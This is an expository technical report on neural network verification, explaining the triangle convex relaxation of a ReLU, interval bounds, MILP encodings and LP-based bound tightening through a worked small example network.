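# The triangle relaxation: the tightest convex bound on a single ReLU

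## What a neural network verifier computes

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in some set, usually an infinite one. Much of the interest in it comes from adversarial examples, pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice that an image classifier can label wrongly even though it labelled the originals correctly. A search that finds no adversarial example near a picture doesn't show that none exists, so a verifier tries to settle the question with a proof. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), the report on the latest round of the field's annual competition, still describes verification as an open problem.

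### Network, region, margin

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the list of numbers it receives by a matrix of weights and adds a constant to each result, which gives one number z per neuron, called the pre-activation. The neuron then applies an activation function to z. Here that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the output a = max(0, z), so a positive z passes through unchanged and anything else becomes 0. The last layer normally has no ReLU and returns one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. For example, Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network with three ReLUs that returns the larger of two numbers by computing max(0, x1 - x2) + max(0, x2) - max(0, -x2).

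The set of allowed inputs is the input region. For images it is usually a box in which each pixel may change by at most ε and must stay within the valid range of pixel values. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. One of their input regions contains every situation in which the other aircraft is more than 55,947 feet away and much slower than the system's own aircraft.

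The requirement is expressed as a number, the margin, which must stay positive over the whole region. For a classifier, the margin is the true class's score minus a rival's, so ten classes give nine margins to check. For the aircraft region above, one particular score must never exceed 1500, so the margin is 1500 minus that score. The verifier must then find the smallest margin over the region, or at least its sign.

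Most verifiers compute only a certified lower bound on the smallest margin, meaning a number proven to be no greater than it. If the bound is positive, every margin in the region is positive and the property holds. A negative bound leaves the question open. For example, if the bound is -0.3, the true minimum could be 0.5, in which case the property holds, or -0.3, in which case it fails. The bound also doesn't come with an input that violates the property. *(DNN)^2* (2026) notes that relaxed bounds in general can be loose enough to leave a query undecided even when the network is safe. The competition awards 10 points for a proof or a counterexample and none for "unknown", and it deducts 150 for a wrong answer. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept a reported violation only if its input breaks the requirement when run through the network.

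### Why the exact minimum is expensive

A ReLU has two cases, active (z positive, output z) and inactive (z zero or negative, output 0). Fixing the case of every neuron reduces the network to one linear function on a flat-sided piece of the region, where the smallest margin is easy to find. But Katz and colleagues note that n ReLUs can force a solver through 2^n sub-problems, and their aircraft networks had 300 ReLUs each. Suppose a proof shows that z always lies in a pre-activation interval [l, u]. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always active, and if u is at most 0, it is always inactive. Only the remaining neurons, whose intervals contain both positive and negative values, add to the number of combinations. These are called unstable neurons.

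No known method avoids this blow-up in every case, and there is a formal reason to doubt that one exists. Deciding whether some input in the region violates the requirement is NP-complete, so it belongs to a large family of problems for which a fast general method for one would give a fast method for all. Katz and colleagues announced this result in 2017, but their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange repaired in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). A problem in NP must have short evidence for every "yes" answer. Katz and colleagues had proposed a violating input as the evidence, without showing that one can always be written in few enough digits. Sälzer and Lange instead recorded whether each ReLU is active, which takes one bit per ReLU. To show that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, both papers translate a logic puzzle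 (3-SAT) into a network, which requires inputs that are exactly or nearly 0 or 1. The original device for enforcing this also allowed every value in between, so Sälzer and Lange replaced it with max(0, 1/2 - x) + max(0, x - 1/2) - 1/2, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

Restricting the shape of the network does not make the problem much easier. Sälzer and Lange proved it hard for a single hidden layer and one output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves it NP-complete for deep networks only four neurons wide. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded. These are worst-case results, and a particular network may be far easier to verify.

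Exact verification can be very slow in the worst case, but it may be much faster on a given network. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote the network as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a system of linear constraints in which some variables may take only the values 0 and 1. Only unstable neurons need such a variable, one each. On one classifier of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1, they found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and a proof of robustness for all the others. They also handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, largely because most of those neurons were stable. If an exact verifier runs out of time, the query stays undetermined, as it can with an incomplete one.

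An attack gives an upper bound on the same minimum, because the margin at any permitted input is at least as large as the smallest one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard choice in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. PGD starts at a point in the region and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases the loss, moving back into the region if it has left. The true minimum lies between the certified lower bound and the smallest margin PGD has found. If PGD finds a negative margin, the property is false and the input is a counterexample. If it doesn't, that only suggests the property holds. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, but they concede that isolated worse points could exist. Gowal, Dvijotham and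 colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. Their network still classified an image of an eight correctly after 200 PGD steps with 10 restarts, but exhaustive search then found a permitted change that made the network classify it as a two.

### Relaxations and linear programs

A convex relaxation produces a lower bound by replacing the problem with a larger one that is easier to solve. A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, and minimising a linear quantity over a convex set is generally tractable. The graph of a ReLU has a bend, so it is not convex, and the relaxation replaces it with a convex set that contains it. The usual choice is the triangle that Ehlers (2017) described by three linear inequalities in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward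 Neural Networks*. The enlarged problem contains every computation the network can perform, plus some that it cannot, so its minimum never exceeds the true one and is therefore a certified lower bound. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) state this formally in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. However, the relaxed minimum may occur at a computation that no input produces. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, relies on fast bounds of this family and splits neurons into their two cases where the bounds are too loose.

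Replacing every ReLU with linear inequalities turns the problem into a linear program, which minimises a linear expression subject to linear constraints. Solvers do this in polynomial time. Multiplying each constraint by a number (non-negative if the constraint is an inequality) and adding the results gives another true inequality. If the multipliers make its left side equal to the quantity of interest, its right side is a bound on that quantity. Finding the best multipliers is also a linear program, called the dual, and any multipliers that meet this condition are a feasible point of it. Weak duality, which matters a great deal for verification, is the statement that every feasible dual point gives a valid bound, even if it isn't the best one.

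*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) gives an example in which an input x lies between 0 and 1 and a neuron computes z = x - 3/4, with ReLU output a. The bound on a follows from three inequalities: a - z/4 ≤ 3/16 (one side of the triangle), z - x ≤ -3/4, and x ≤ 1. Multiplying these by 1, 1/4 and 1/4 and adding them cancels z and x, leaving a ≤ 1/4. Anyone can check this bound by redoing the addition, without running a solver, which is why *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the dual as turning verification into a checkable inequality. Any nonnegative multipliers that cancel the variables give a valid bound, so a program can stop early or choose its multipliers by a simple rule and still return a correct result.

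### The example network

The rest of the report uses one network small enough to solve by hand. Its inputs x1 and x2 each lie in [-1, 1], a box of radius ε = 1 around the point (0, 0). The first layer has three neurons:

- z1 = x1 + x2
- z2 = x1 - x2
- z3 = x1 + 1

Their ReLU outputs are a1, a2 and a3. A second layer has one neuron, with z4 = a1 + a2 - 1 and output a4. The three margins to check are 2.5 - a1 - a2 (query A), a1 + a2 - a3 + 1.2 (query B), and 2.1 - a4 (query C).

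Since x1 is never below -1, z3 is never negative. The third neuron is therefore stable, and a3 equals x1 + 1, so Query B equals a1 + a2 - x1 + 0.2. The first two neurons are unstable, which leaves four cases, each covering a quarter of the square.

| Active neurons | Where in the box | a1 + a2 | Smallest A | Query B | Smallest B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | x1 ≥ abs(x2) | 2·x1 | 0.5 | x1 + 0.2 | 0.2 |
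| 1 only | x2 ≥ abs(x1) | x1 + x2 | 0.5 | x2 + 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 only | -x2 ≥ abs(x1) | x1 - x2 | 0.5 | -x2 + 0.2 | 0.2 |
| neither | -x1 ≥ abs(x2) | 0 | 2.5 | -x1 + 0.2 | 0.2 |

All three properties hold. The exact minimum of A is 0.5. It occurs along the whole edge x1 = 1 because a1 + a2 = (1 + x2) + (1 - x2) = 2 there for every x2. The exact minimum of B is 0.2, at the origin. For C, the sum a1 + a2 never exceeds 2, so z4 and a4 never exceed 1, and the minimum is 1.1.

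Even at this size, PGD's result on query A depends on its starting point. From (0.3, 0.1), for example, it moves right to the edge x1 = 1 and finds the true minimum, 0.5. At (-0.5, 0), both unstable neurons are inactive, so the margin is flat at 2.5, the gradient is zero and PGD never moves. The same happens for starting points in a quarter of the box, which is why attackers restart from many random points.

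The first row of the table also illustrates weak duality on query B. The task is to minimise x1 + 0.2 subject to x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 - x2 ≥ 0 and x1 ≥ -1. Adding half of each of the first two constraints gives x1 ≥ 0 and the bound 0.2, which is exact. Using only the third constraint gives x1 ≥ -1 and the bound -0.8, which is correct but useless.

Interval arithmetic takes the least computation of any certified bounding method. It pushes a lower and an upper limit through the network one layer at a time. At a linear step, it passes the centres of the incoming intervals through the weights as usual and multiplies the half-widths by the absolute values of the weights. Gowal and colleagues estimate that this takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. Here z1 has centre 0 and half-width 1 + 1, so its interval is [-2, 2], and z2 has the same interval. The interval for z3 is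 [0, 2]. These first-layer intervals are exact because x1 and x2 vary independently, and Tjeng and colleagues use this fact to skip more computationally demanding methods at that layer. A ReLU replaces any negative endpoint with zero, so a1, a2 and a3 all lie in [0, 2].

The bound on A is then 2.5 - 2 - 2 = -1.5, and the bound on B is 0 + 0 - 2 + 1.2 = -0.8. In the second layer, z4 lies in [-1, 3], so a4 is at most 3 and the bound on C is 2.1 - 3 = -0.9.

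| Query | Margin | Exact minimum | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 - a1 - a2 | 0.5 | -1.5 |
| B | a1 + a2 - a3 + 1.2 | 0.2 | -0.8 |
| C | 2.1 - a4 | 1.1 | -0.9 |

Interval arithmetic proves none of the three true properties, because an interval doesn't record which inputs produce its end points. The output a1 reaches 2 only at the corner (1, 1), where a2 is 0, and a2 reaches 2 only at (1, -1), where a1 is 0. The bound on A nevertheless uses both maxima at once. In query B, interval arithmetic combines a3 = 2, which requires x1 = 1, with a1 = a2 = 0, which requires x1 to be zero or negative.

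## Drawing the triangle around one ReLU

For the first neuron of the example network, interval arithmetic gave the bounds -2 ≤ z1 ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ a1 ≤ 2. With z1 on the horizontal axis and a1 on the vertical axis, these bounds form a rectangle. The rectangle contains the point z1 = -2, a1 = 2, although a ReLU with input -2 returns 0. A relaxation that constrains a1 and z1 together can exclude such points. For a single ReLU whose input interval extends on both sides of zero, the smallest convex set containing the ReLU's graph is a triangle, and the proof takes only a few lines.

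### The convex hull of the graph

Suppose l < 0 < u. Over [l, u], the graph of a = max(0, z) consists of two line segments, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and one from (0, 0) to (u, u). Any convex set that contains the graph contains these three points, so it also contains the triangle with those points as vertices. The triangle is itself convex, and it contains the graph because the two segments are two of its sides. It is therefore the smallest convex set that contains the graph, which is called the graph's convex hull.

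Each side of the triangle gives one inequality:

- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l)

The third inequality is the upper edge, the line through (l, 0) and (u, u). The limits on z need no separate inequalities, because a ≥ 0 and the upper edge together imply z ≥ l, while a ≥ z and the upper edge imply z ≤ u. For the interval [-2, 2], the upper edge is a ≤ z/2 + 1. *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) uses the same two neurons, x1 + x2 and x1 - x2 on the same box, and gives the same inequality for each.

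Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proves that the upper edge is a genuine side of the hull, so removing it enlarges the set. Some verifiers did without it. According to Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Reluplex kept a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z but used the flat ceiling a ≤ u. The difference is large on the interval [-2, 2]:

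| Set, for z in [-2, 2] | Ceiling on a | Area | Largest a at z = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle from interval arithmetic | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Reluplex's relaxation | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Triangle | z/2 + 1 | 2 | 1 |

The graph of a stable neuron is a single segment, either a = z or a = 0. A segment is already convex, so it is its own convex hull, and the relaxation is exact without a triangle.

A program must treat these cases separately because the upper-edge formula is wrong for them. With l = 1 and u = 2, for example, it becomes a ≤ 2(z - 1), which at z = 1 requires a ≤ 0, while a ≥ z requires a ≥ 1. The linear program would then exclude a computation that the network performs, and its minimum would no longer be a certified lower bound. Bunel and colleagues point out that one can update the bounds so that they have the right signs. Replacing l = 1 by l = 0 turns the formula into a ≤ z, which together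 with a ≥ z gives the correct result, a = z.

### How large the error is

The two lower sides of the triangle are the ReLU's own graph, so the triangle can allow outputs that are too large but never too small. The side along the z-axis has length |l| and the opposite corner has height u, so the area is u|l|/2.

The vertical error at a given z is the distance from the ReLU up to the upper edge. For negative z this distance is u(z - l)/(u - l), which grows as z increases. For positive z it is |l|(u - z)/(u - l), which shrinks as z increases. The largest vertical error is therefore u|l|/(u - l), at z = 0. The average error over the interval is always half the largest. On [-2, 2], the triangle's area is 2 and the largest error is 1.

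Because u and |l| are multiplied together, a lopsided interval has a much smaller maximum error than a symmetric one of the same width. The maximum error is 0.0975 for [-0.1, 3.9] and 1 for [-2, 2]. It is always smaller than both u and |l|, so a neuron that is barely unstable adds little error. Halving both u and l halves the maximum error and quarters the area.

For one neuron in isolation, minimizing a linear expression in z and a over the triangle gives the same result as minimizing it over the ReLU's graph, because the minimum is reached at a corner of the triangle and all three corners lie on the graph. The triangle's error matters when other constraints keep the solution away from the corners. For instance, if the rest of the problem requires z1 = 0, the triangle allows any a1 between 0 and 1, while the ReLU gives a1 = 0.

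### From one neuron to a whole layer

If the verifier has only an interval for each neuron's input, the convex hull of a layer is the product of the neurons' separate triangles. Adding constraints between neurons cannot give a smaller convex set that still contains every possible input and output of the layer.

Two neurons have graphs G1 and G2 over their intervals. The intervals alone don't restrict which values of z1 can occur with which values of z2, so the layer's graph is the product of G1 and G2, the set of all pairs of a point from G1 and a point from G2. The product of the two triangles is convex and contains this graph, so the graph's convex hull can't be larger than that product.

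It can't be smaller either. Let P be any point of the first triangle and Q any point of the second. Each is a weighted average of its triangle's corners. The pair (P, Q) is then a weighted average of the nine pairs of corners, where each pair's weight is the product of its two corners' weights. These nine products are non-negative and add up to 1. Every pair of corners belongs to the layer's graph, so (P, Q) belongs to the graph's convex hull. Adding the remaining neurons one at a time extends the argument to any layer.

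In the example network, the relaxation allows a1 = a2 = 1 at the input (0, 0), where the network computes a1 = a2 = 0. Each neuron's point (0, 1) is halfway between the corners (-2, 0) and (2, 2), so the combined point is the average of four pairs of corners. One of those pairs has z1 = z2 = 2, which would need x1 = 2, outside the input box. The relaxation still includes that pair because the two intervals describe a full square, while the true pairs (z1, z2) fill only the diamond abs(z1) + abs(z2) ≤ 2 inside it.

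Salman and colleagues prove the single-neuron and layer results for activation functions in general, replacing the triangle's sides with the greatest convex function below the activation function and the smallest concave function above it. ReLU is convex, so it is its own lower bound. Its upper bound is the triangle's upper edge, because a concave function that is at least 0 at z = l and at least u at z = u stays on or above the segment from (l, 0) to (u, u). Three straight lines are enough for ReLU, but for tanh, an S-shaped activation function, the hull's boundary includes parts of the curve itself.

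The proof starts from the fact that a closed convex set is the intersection of all the half-planes that contain it. Some of those half-planes bound a from below and give the lower function, others bound a from above and give the upper function, and the rest bound only z and give the interval.

The layer result requires that no two outputs of the layer depend on the same pre-activation, a condition Salman and colleagues call non-interactivity. Ordinary ReLU layers meet it, and so do MaxPool layers, which return the largest value in each window of inputs, if the windows don't overlap. A layer that computes both max(0, z) and max(0, -z) from one z violates it. The difference between those two outputs always equals z, but over [-2, 2] the separate hulls allow outputs of 1 and 0 at z = 0.

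### The same triangle inside the integer program

The triangle also appears in exact verification. In the integer program of Tjeng and colleagues, each unstable neuron's binary variable δ equals 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not, and four inequalities tie it to z and a:

- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ uδ
- a ≤ z - l(1 - δ)

If δ = 0, the third inequality forces a = 0, and then a ≥ z forces z ≤ 0. If δ = 1, the fourth inequality becomes a ≤ z, which with a ≥ z gives a = z. The constraints therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly. In integer programming, this is called a big-M encoding, after the traditionally large constant M that switches off a constraint for one value of δ. Here l and u serve as the constants.

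A solver for such problems normally starts by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. We can then eliminate δ by adding multiples of the constraints, as in a proof of a dual bound. Adding |l| times a ≤ uδ to u times a ≤ z - l(1 - δ) cancels the δ terms and leaves (u - l)a ≤ u(z - l), the upper edge of the triangle. Every point the relaxed encoding allows therefore lies in the triangle.

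For the converse, Bunel and colleagues observe that at a fixed z, the ceiling uδ rises with δ while the ceiling z - l(1 - δ) falls. The limit on a is therefore loosest where the two meet, at δ = (z - l)/(u - l), where both equal u(z - l)/(u - l). Every point of the triangle therefore satisfies the relaxed encoding for that δ. On [-2, 2] with z = 0, δ = 1/4 gives ceilings of 0.5 and 1.5, so a can be at most 0.5. With δ = 1/2, both ceilings are 1, the height of the triangle there.

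In the three variables z, a and δ, the relaxed constraints describe a tetrahedron with corners (l, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (u, u, 1). Ignoring δ merges the two middle corners and leaves the triangle. All four corners have δ equal to 0 or 1. In *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018), Anderson, Huchette and colleagues call an encoding with this property ideal, and they state that the big-M encoding is ideal for a ReLU with a single bounded input. They caution that combining the encodings of several neurons can lose this property. A solver can then find a minimum with fractional values of δ, which correspond to no real computation, and it has to split the problem into cases.

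The triangle appears only if the encoding uses l and u separately. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, used one constant M for both sides, with M at least as large as |l| and u. Eliminating δ then gives a ≤ (z + M)/2. For the example's fourth neuron, with interval [-1, 3] and M = 3, this allows a4 = 1.5 at z4 = 0, where the triangle allows 0.75. Both encodings are exact when δ is restricted to 0 and 1, so the choice affects only how much work the solver does. Cheng and colleagues knew that a large M weakens the linear program and used interval arithmetic to keep it small. Bunel and colleagues later compared the two encodings on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and the single-M encoding did worse.

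### What "tightest" ranges over

Researchers who call the triangle optimal or tightest are comparing it with other convex sets in the two variables z and a that contain the ReLU's graph, given only the interval of z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) defines the triangle's optimality in this sense, as the convex hull of the two-variable set. The triangle lies inside every other such set, so none of them can give a better bound on any objective. There are several ways to get better bounds outside this comparison.

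One way to shrink the triangle is to find a narrower interval. Interval arithmetic puts z4 in [-1, 3], but the true maximum of z4 is 1, so [-1, 1] is also a valid interval. Over [-1, 3] the triangle has area 1.5 and a largest error of 0.75. Over [-1, 1] both are 0.5. Each triangle is the tightest convex bound for its interval, but a verifier that can prove only the wider interval must use the larger triangle.

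Using more variables can also tighten the relaxation. The pre-activation z is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs, and Anderson and colleagues show that treating those inputs as separate variables gives a smaller hull. Singh and colleagues stress that the triangle is optimal only in the plane of z and a, and they relax several neurons together. Over the diamond of (z1, z2) pairs that can actually occur, their joint relaxation of the first two neurons limits a1 + a2 to 1 at the input (0, 0), where the separate triangles allow 2.

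Salman and colleagues use "optimal" to describe only the single constraint that links a layer's pre-activations to its outputs. They note that for deeper networks, the convex hull of everything the whole network can compute is strictly smaller than the set the triangles describe, even if every interval is as narrow as possible.

### Ehlers's two claims of tightness

The triangle entered neural network verification as part of Planet, Ehlers's verifier. Planet used a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for consistent true-or-false assignments, to choose which neurons were active. A linear program built from the triangles let Planet abandon a partial choice as soon as no input could satisfy it. Many papers still call the triangle the Planet relaxation, including *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), which derives it from the integer program by eliminating δ.

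Ehlers's paper, from May 2017, appears to be the first to state the triangle for neural networks, though *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) instead cites four papers from 2018 and 2019. Cheng and colleagues published their integer program in the same month as Ehlers but did not work out what its relaxation looks like in z and a. The same three inequalities may well appear in older work on optimisation, since big-M encodings were already standard in integer programming and Salman and colleagues describe their own proof of the hull as elementary.

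Ehlers also gave linear constraints for MaxPool neurons and called them "the tightest linear constraints" possible. If a MaxPool neuron has inputs c1 to ck with lower limits l1 to lk, its output d must be at least as large as each input, and at most (c1 − l1) + ... + (ck − lk) + max(l1, ..., lk). Salman and colleagues state that these constraints are not optimal, and an example with two inputs in [0, 1] confirms it. The upper constraint is then d ≤ c1 + c2, which allows d = 2 at c1 = c2 = 1, although the true maximum is 1. The convex hull also satisfies d ≤ 1.

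The two sides disagree because they assume different information about the inputs. Ehlers remarks that his constraint needs only their lower limits. If c1 ≥ 0 and c2 ≥ 0 were the only information, he would be right. The point (1, 1) lies halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), where the maximum is 2, so any convex set containing the graph would have to allow d = 2 at (1, 1). An upper limit of 1 on each input excludes (2, 0) and (0, 2), and a verifier normally has such limits, since the ReLU triangle needs them too.

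Rewriting the maximum as c2 + max(0, c1 - c2) and drawing a triangle around that ReLU doesn't recover the hull either. The difference c1 - c2 lies in [-1, 1], so the triangle gives d ≤ (c1 + c2 + 1)/2, which is 1.5 at (1, 1). The difference is 0 there, as it is at (0, 0), so a constraint on the difference alone can't use the fact that c1 and c2 are both at their upper limits.

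## Finding the interval that fixes each triangle

A verifier needs the lower and upper limits, l and u, of a neuron's pre-activation z before it can write the upper edge of the neuron's triangle, a ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l). The limits of z1 and z2 in the example network follow directly from the input box. The limits of z4 = a1 + a2 - 1 take more work because z4 depends on two ReLU outputs, and the triangles of the first two neurons determine which outputs the relaxation allows.

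### One layer at a time

A verifier usually works forwards from the input. It computes the first layer's intervals, draws a triangle for each unstable neuron, uses those triangles to bound the second layer's pre-activations, and repeats this for each later layer up to the margin. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write this recursion compactly in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*. Suppose a procedure can lower-bound any linear expression in one layer's outputs. Each pre-activation z in the next layer is such an expression, so applying the procedure to z gives l, and applying it to -z and negating the result gives u.

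A verifier can bound the neurons in a layer in parallel because they don't depend on each other, but it has to finish each layer before starting the next. Salman and colleagues note that a loose interval early in the network loosens every interval that depends on it, which can be a serious problem in very deep networks.

The limits l and u have to be fixed numbers before a linear programming solver starts. Solving a single program in which they are also unknowns would be simpler, but that program would not be linear because the upper edge multiplies u by z (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020, *Fast and Complete*).

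### Three ways to bound z4

Interval arithmetic gave z4 the interval [-1, 3], using only the ranges of a1 and a2.

A backward pass replaces each ReLU output with one straight line from its triangle and substitutes back to the inputs. For the upper limit of z4, it uses the two upper edges, a1 ≤ z1/2 + 1 and a2 ≤ z2/2 + 1. Adding them gives a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 2, because z1 + z2 = 2·x1. So z4 is at most x1 + 1, which is at most 2. For the lower limit, it replaces each output with a line αz, with slope α between 0 and 1. Slopes of 0 give z4 ≥ -1, while slopes of 1 give z4 ≥ 2·x1 - 1, which can be as low as -3. A bad choice of slopes can therefore give a looser limit than interval arithmetic. Both methods give valid limits, so a verifier can run both and keep the tighter limit on each side.

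The third way is to solve two linear programs (LPs), one to minimise z4 and one to maximise it, subject to the input box and the triangles of the first layer. The maximum is 2, reached at x1 = 1, x2 = 0 with a1 = a2 = 1.5. The minimum is -1, reached at the origin with both outputs 0. The LP interval always lies inside the intervals from the other two methods. Interval arithmetic uses only the constraints 0 ≤ a ≤ u, which the triangle implies, and a backward pass adds up constraints of the same LPs, each scaled by a particular multiplier.

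Query C, whose margin is 2.1 - a4, can be proved with the interval [-1, 2] but not with [-1, 3]. With [-1, 3], the triangle's upper edge is a4 ≤ 3(z4 + 1)/4. The first-layer triangles still keep z4 at or below 2 in the final program, but at z4 = 2 this edge allows a4 = 2.25, so the program returns 2.1 - 2.25 = -0.15. With [-1, 2], the upper edge is a4 ≤ 2(z4 + 1)/3, which allows only a4 = 2 at z4 = 2, so the program returns 0.1.

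| How the verifier bounds z4 | Interval | Final program on query C |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [-1, 3] | -0.15 |
| Backward pass, slopes 1 | [-3, 2] | 0.1 |
| Backward pass, slopes 0 | [-1, 2] | 0.1 |
| Two linear programs | [-1, 2] | 0.1 |
| Two integer programs (exact) | [-1, 1] | 1.1 |

The backward pass does as well as the LPs here, but that isn't guaranteed in larger networks. Only the upper limit matters for this query, so the loose lower limit of -3 doesn't affect the answer.

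Interval arithmetic takes the least computation of the three methods. A backward pass for a neuron goes through all the earlier layers, so the total work grows roughly with the square of the depth. The LP method needs two programs per neuron, or 20,000 for a network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons, and the programs get bigger with each layer. According to *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026), the LP method scales poorly with both depth and width. Salman and colleagues spread the programs for each layer over a cluster with 1,000 CPU nodes.

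A neuron needs no LP if a quickly computed interval already shows that it is stable. Because of weak duality, a verifier can also stop solving an LP early and use the bound reached so far, as *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018) suggests.

### Why narrower intervals give the best bound

Suppose the interval [l', u'] lies inside [l, u]. The triangle over [l, u] is convex and contains the ReLU's graph over [l, u], so it also contains the graph over [l', u']. The triangle over [l', u'] is the smallest convex set that contains the graph over [l', u'], so it lies inside the larger triangle. The same argument applies if the neuron is stable over the narrower interval, but the smaller set is then a line segment.

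Salman and colleagues use the name LP-ALL for the method that solves two LPs for every neuron and then one for each margin. LP-LAST solves only the final programs and takes its intervals from backward passes, and LP-GREEDY uses backward passes for everything. The nesting of triangles implies that LP-ALL gives the best bound of any method that meets two conditions:

- It encloses each ReLU separately in a convex set in z and a that contains the ReLU's graph over its interval.
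- It derives each interval from the input region and the sets it has drawn for earlier layers.

The proof is by induction on the layers. In the first layer, LP-ALL's intervals are exact, so they lie inside any other valid intervals. If LP-ALL's intervals lie inside the other method's in the first k layers, then each of LP-ALL's triangles lies inside the triangle over the other method's interval, which lies inside whatever convex set the other method uses. The other method therefore allows every combination of values that LP-ALL allows in these layers. Shrinking the set can't raise a maximum or lower a minimum, so LP-ALL's intervals in layer k + 1 also lie inside the other method's. The same step applied to the margin shows that LP-ALL's certified lower bound is at least as high as the other method's.

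The optimality holds only under these two conditions. For instance, a verifier can compute an interval with an integer program that treats the earlier ReLUs exactly. In the example, this gives z4 the interval [-1, 1], and the final triangle program then returns 1.1, the exact minimum of query C. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) argues that tightening the intervals further requires the integer program's binary variables. However, *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) reports that the effort of solving these programs soon exceeds what the narrower intervals save later, and uses only the LP version.

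### Adding the negated property

Ehlers drops the second condition. He starts with intervals from interval arithmetic and uses them to build a linear program for the whole network. Because his verifier searches for an input that violates the property, he adds the negated property as a constraint. He then minimises and maximises each node's value subject to all the constraints. This gives narrower intervals and therefore smaller triangles, and he suggests repeating the process several times.

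Query A shows how much this can help. Its margin is 2.5 - a1 - a2, and the inequality a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3 gives a lower bound of -0.5. LP-ALL can't improve on that, because the intervals for z1 and z2 are already exact. Ehlers's method adds the constraint a1 + a2 ≥ 2.5, which every violating input must satisfy. Together with a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 2, it gives x1 ≥ 0.5. Since x2 lies between -1 and 1, the intervals for z1 and z2 then shrink from [-2, 2] to [-0.5, 2].

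The upper edge over [-0.5, 2] is a ≤ 0.8z + 0.4. Adding the two edges gives a1 + a2 ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. This contradicts a1 + a2 ≥ 2.5, so the program has no solution and query A holds.

The proof is valid because a real violating input would satisfy every constraint in every round, so no round could remove it. The method can do better than LP-ALL because its intervals need to hold only for inputs that might violate the property. For example, the input (-1, 0) gives z1 = -1, which is outside the new interval, but its margin is 2.5, so it is irrelevant to the search. However, the verifier can't reuse these intervals for another query, so a ten-class classifier needs a separate tightening for each of its nine margins.

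Other information about the output can play the same role. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* allows known limits on the output in its programs. One procedure in *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) keeps the later layers, with relaxed ReLUs, while it bounds a neuron in an earlier layer. Without such information, the later layers don't affect the LP, because every combination of values that the earlier triangles allow can be extended through the later ones. A second sweep through the network would then leave LP-ALL's intervals unchanged.

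With an output constraint, a second sweep can help because a narrower interval in a late layer can narrow an earlier one. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) presents a version that needs no LP solver and runs on a GPU. It goes through the layers from last to first and repeats until the result stops improving. On a control problem, the repetition narrowed the intervals of one hidden layer by two orders of magnitude.

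Kotha and colleagues added the output constraint to α,β-CROWN and tested it on four digit classifiers, with 50 images each. The constraint raised the total number of verified images from 149 to 154. DeepSRGR, an earlier method that uses the same constraint with an LP solver, verified 133. It took between 781 and 8,960 seconds per image on average, while their version, which runs on a GPU, took less than 10. DeepSRGR did verify one more image than their version on one of the four networks. On an object-detection network with 167,000 neurons, α,β-CROWN solved 48 of 116 hard cases within five minutes each, and adding the constraint solved six more. They applied it only to the last two hidden layers of this network, because refining every layer this way takes time that grows with the square of the depth.

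### Optimising the intervals and the bound together

Xu and colleagues found that backward passes can give a better bound than a linear program, which is possible only when the two use different intervals. With the same intervals, a backward pass with the best slopes matches the optimum of the triangle program but can never exceed it.

This happens because the two methods use different intervals. The LP verifiers that Xu and colleagues compared against computed the hidden layers' intervals with little computation, fixed them, and then optimised only the output bound. In Xu and colleagues' own method, α-CROWN, backward passes compute the hidden intervals too, so those intervals depend on the slopes in earlier layers. Gradient steps on the output bound can therefore adjust those slopes to tighten the intervals, which shrinks the triangles for the next step.

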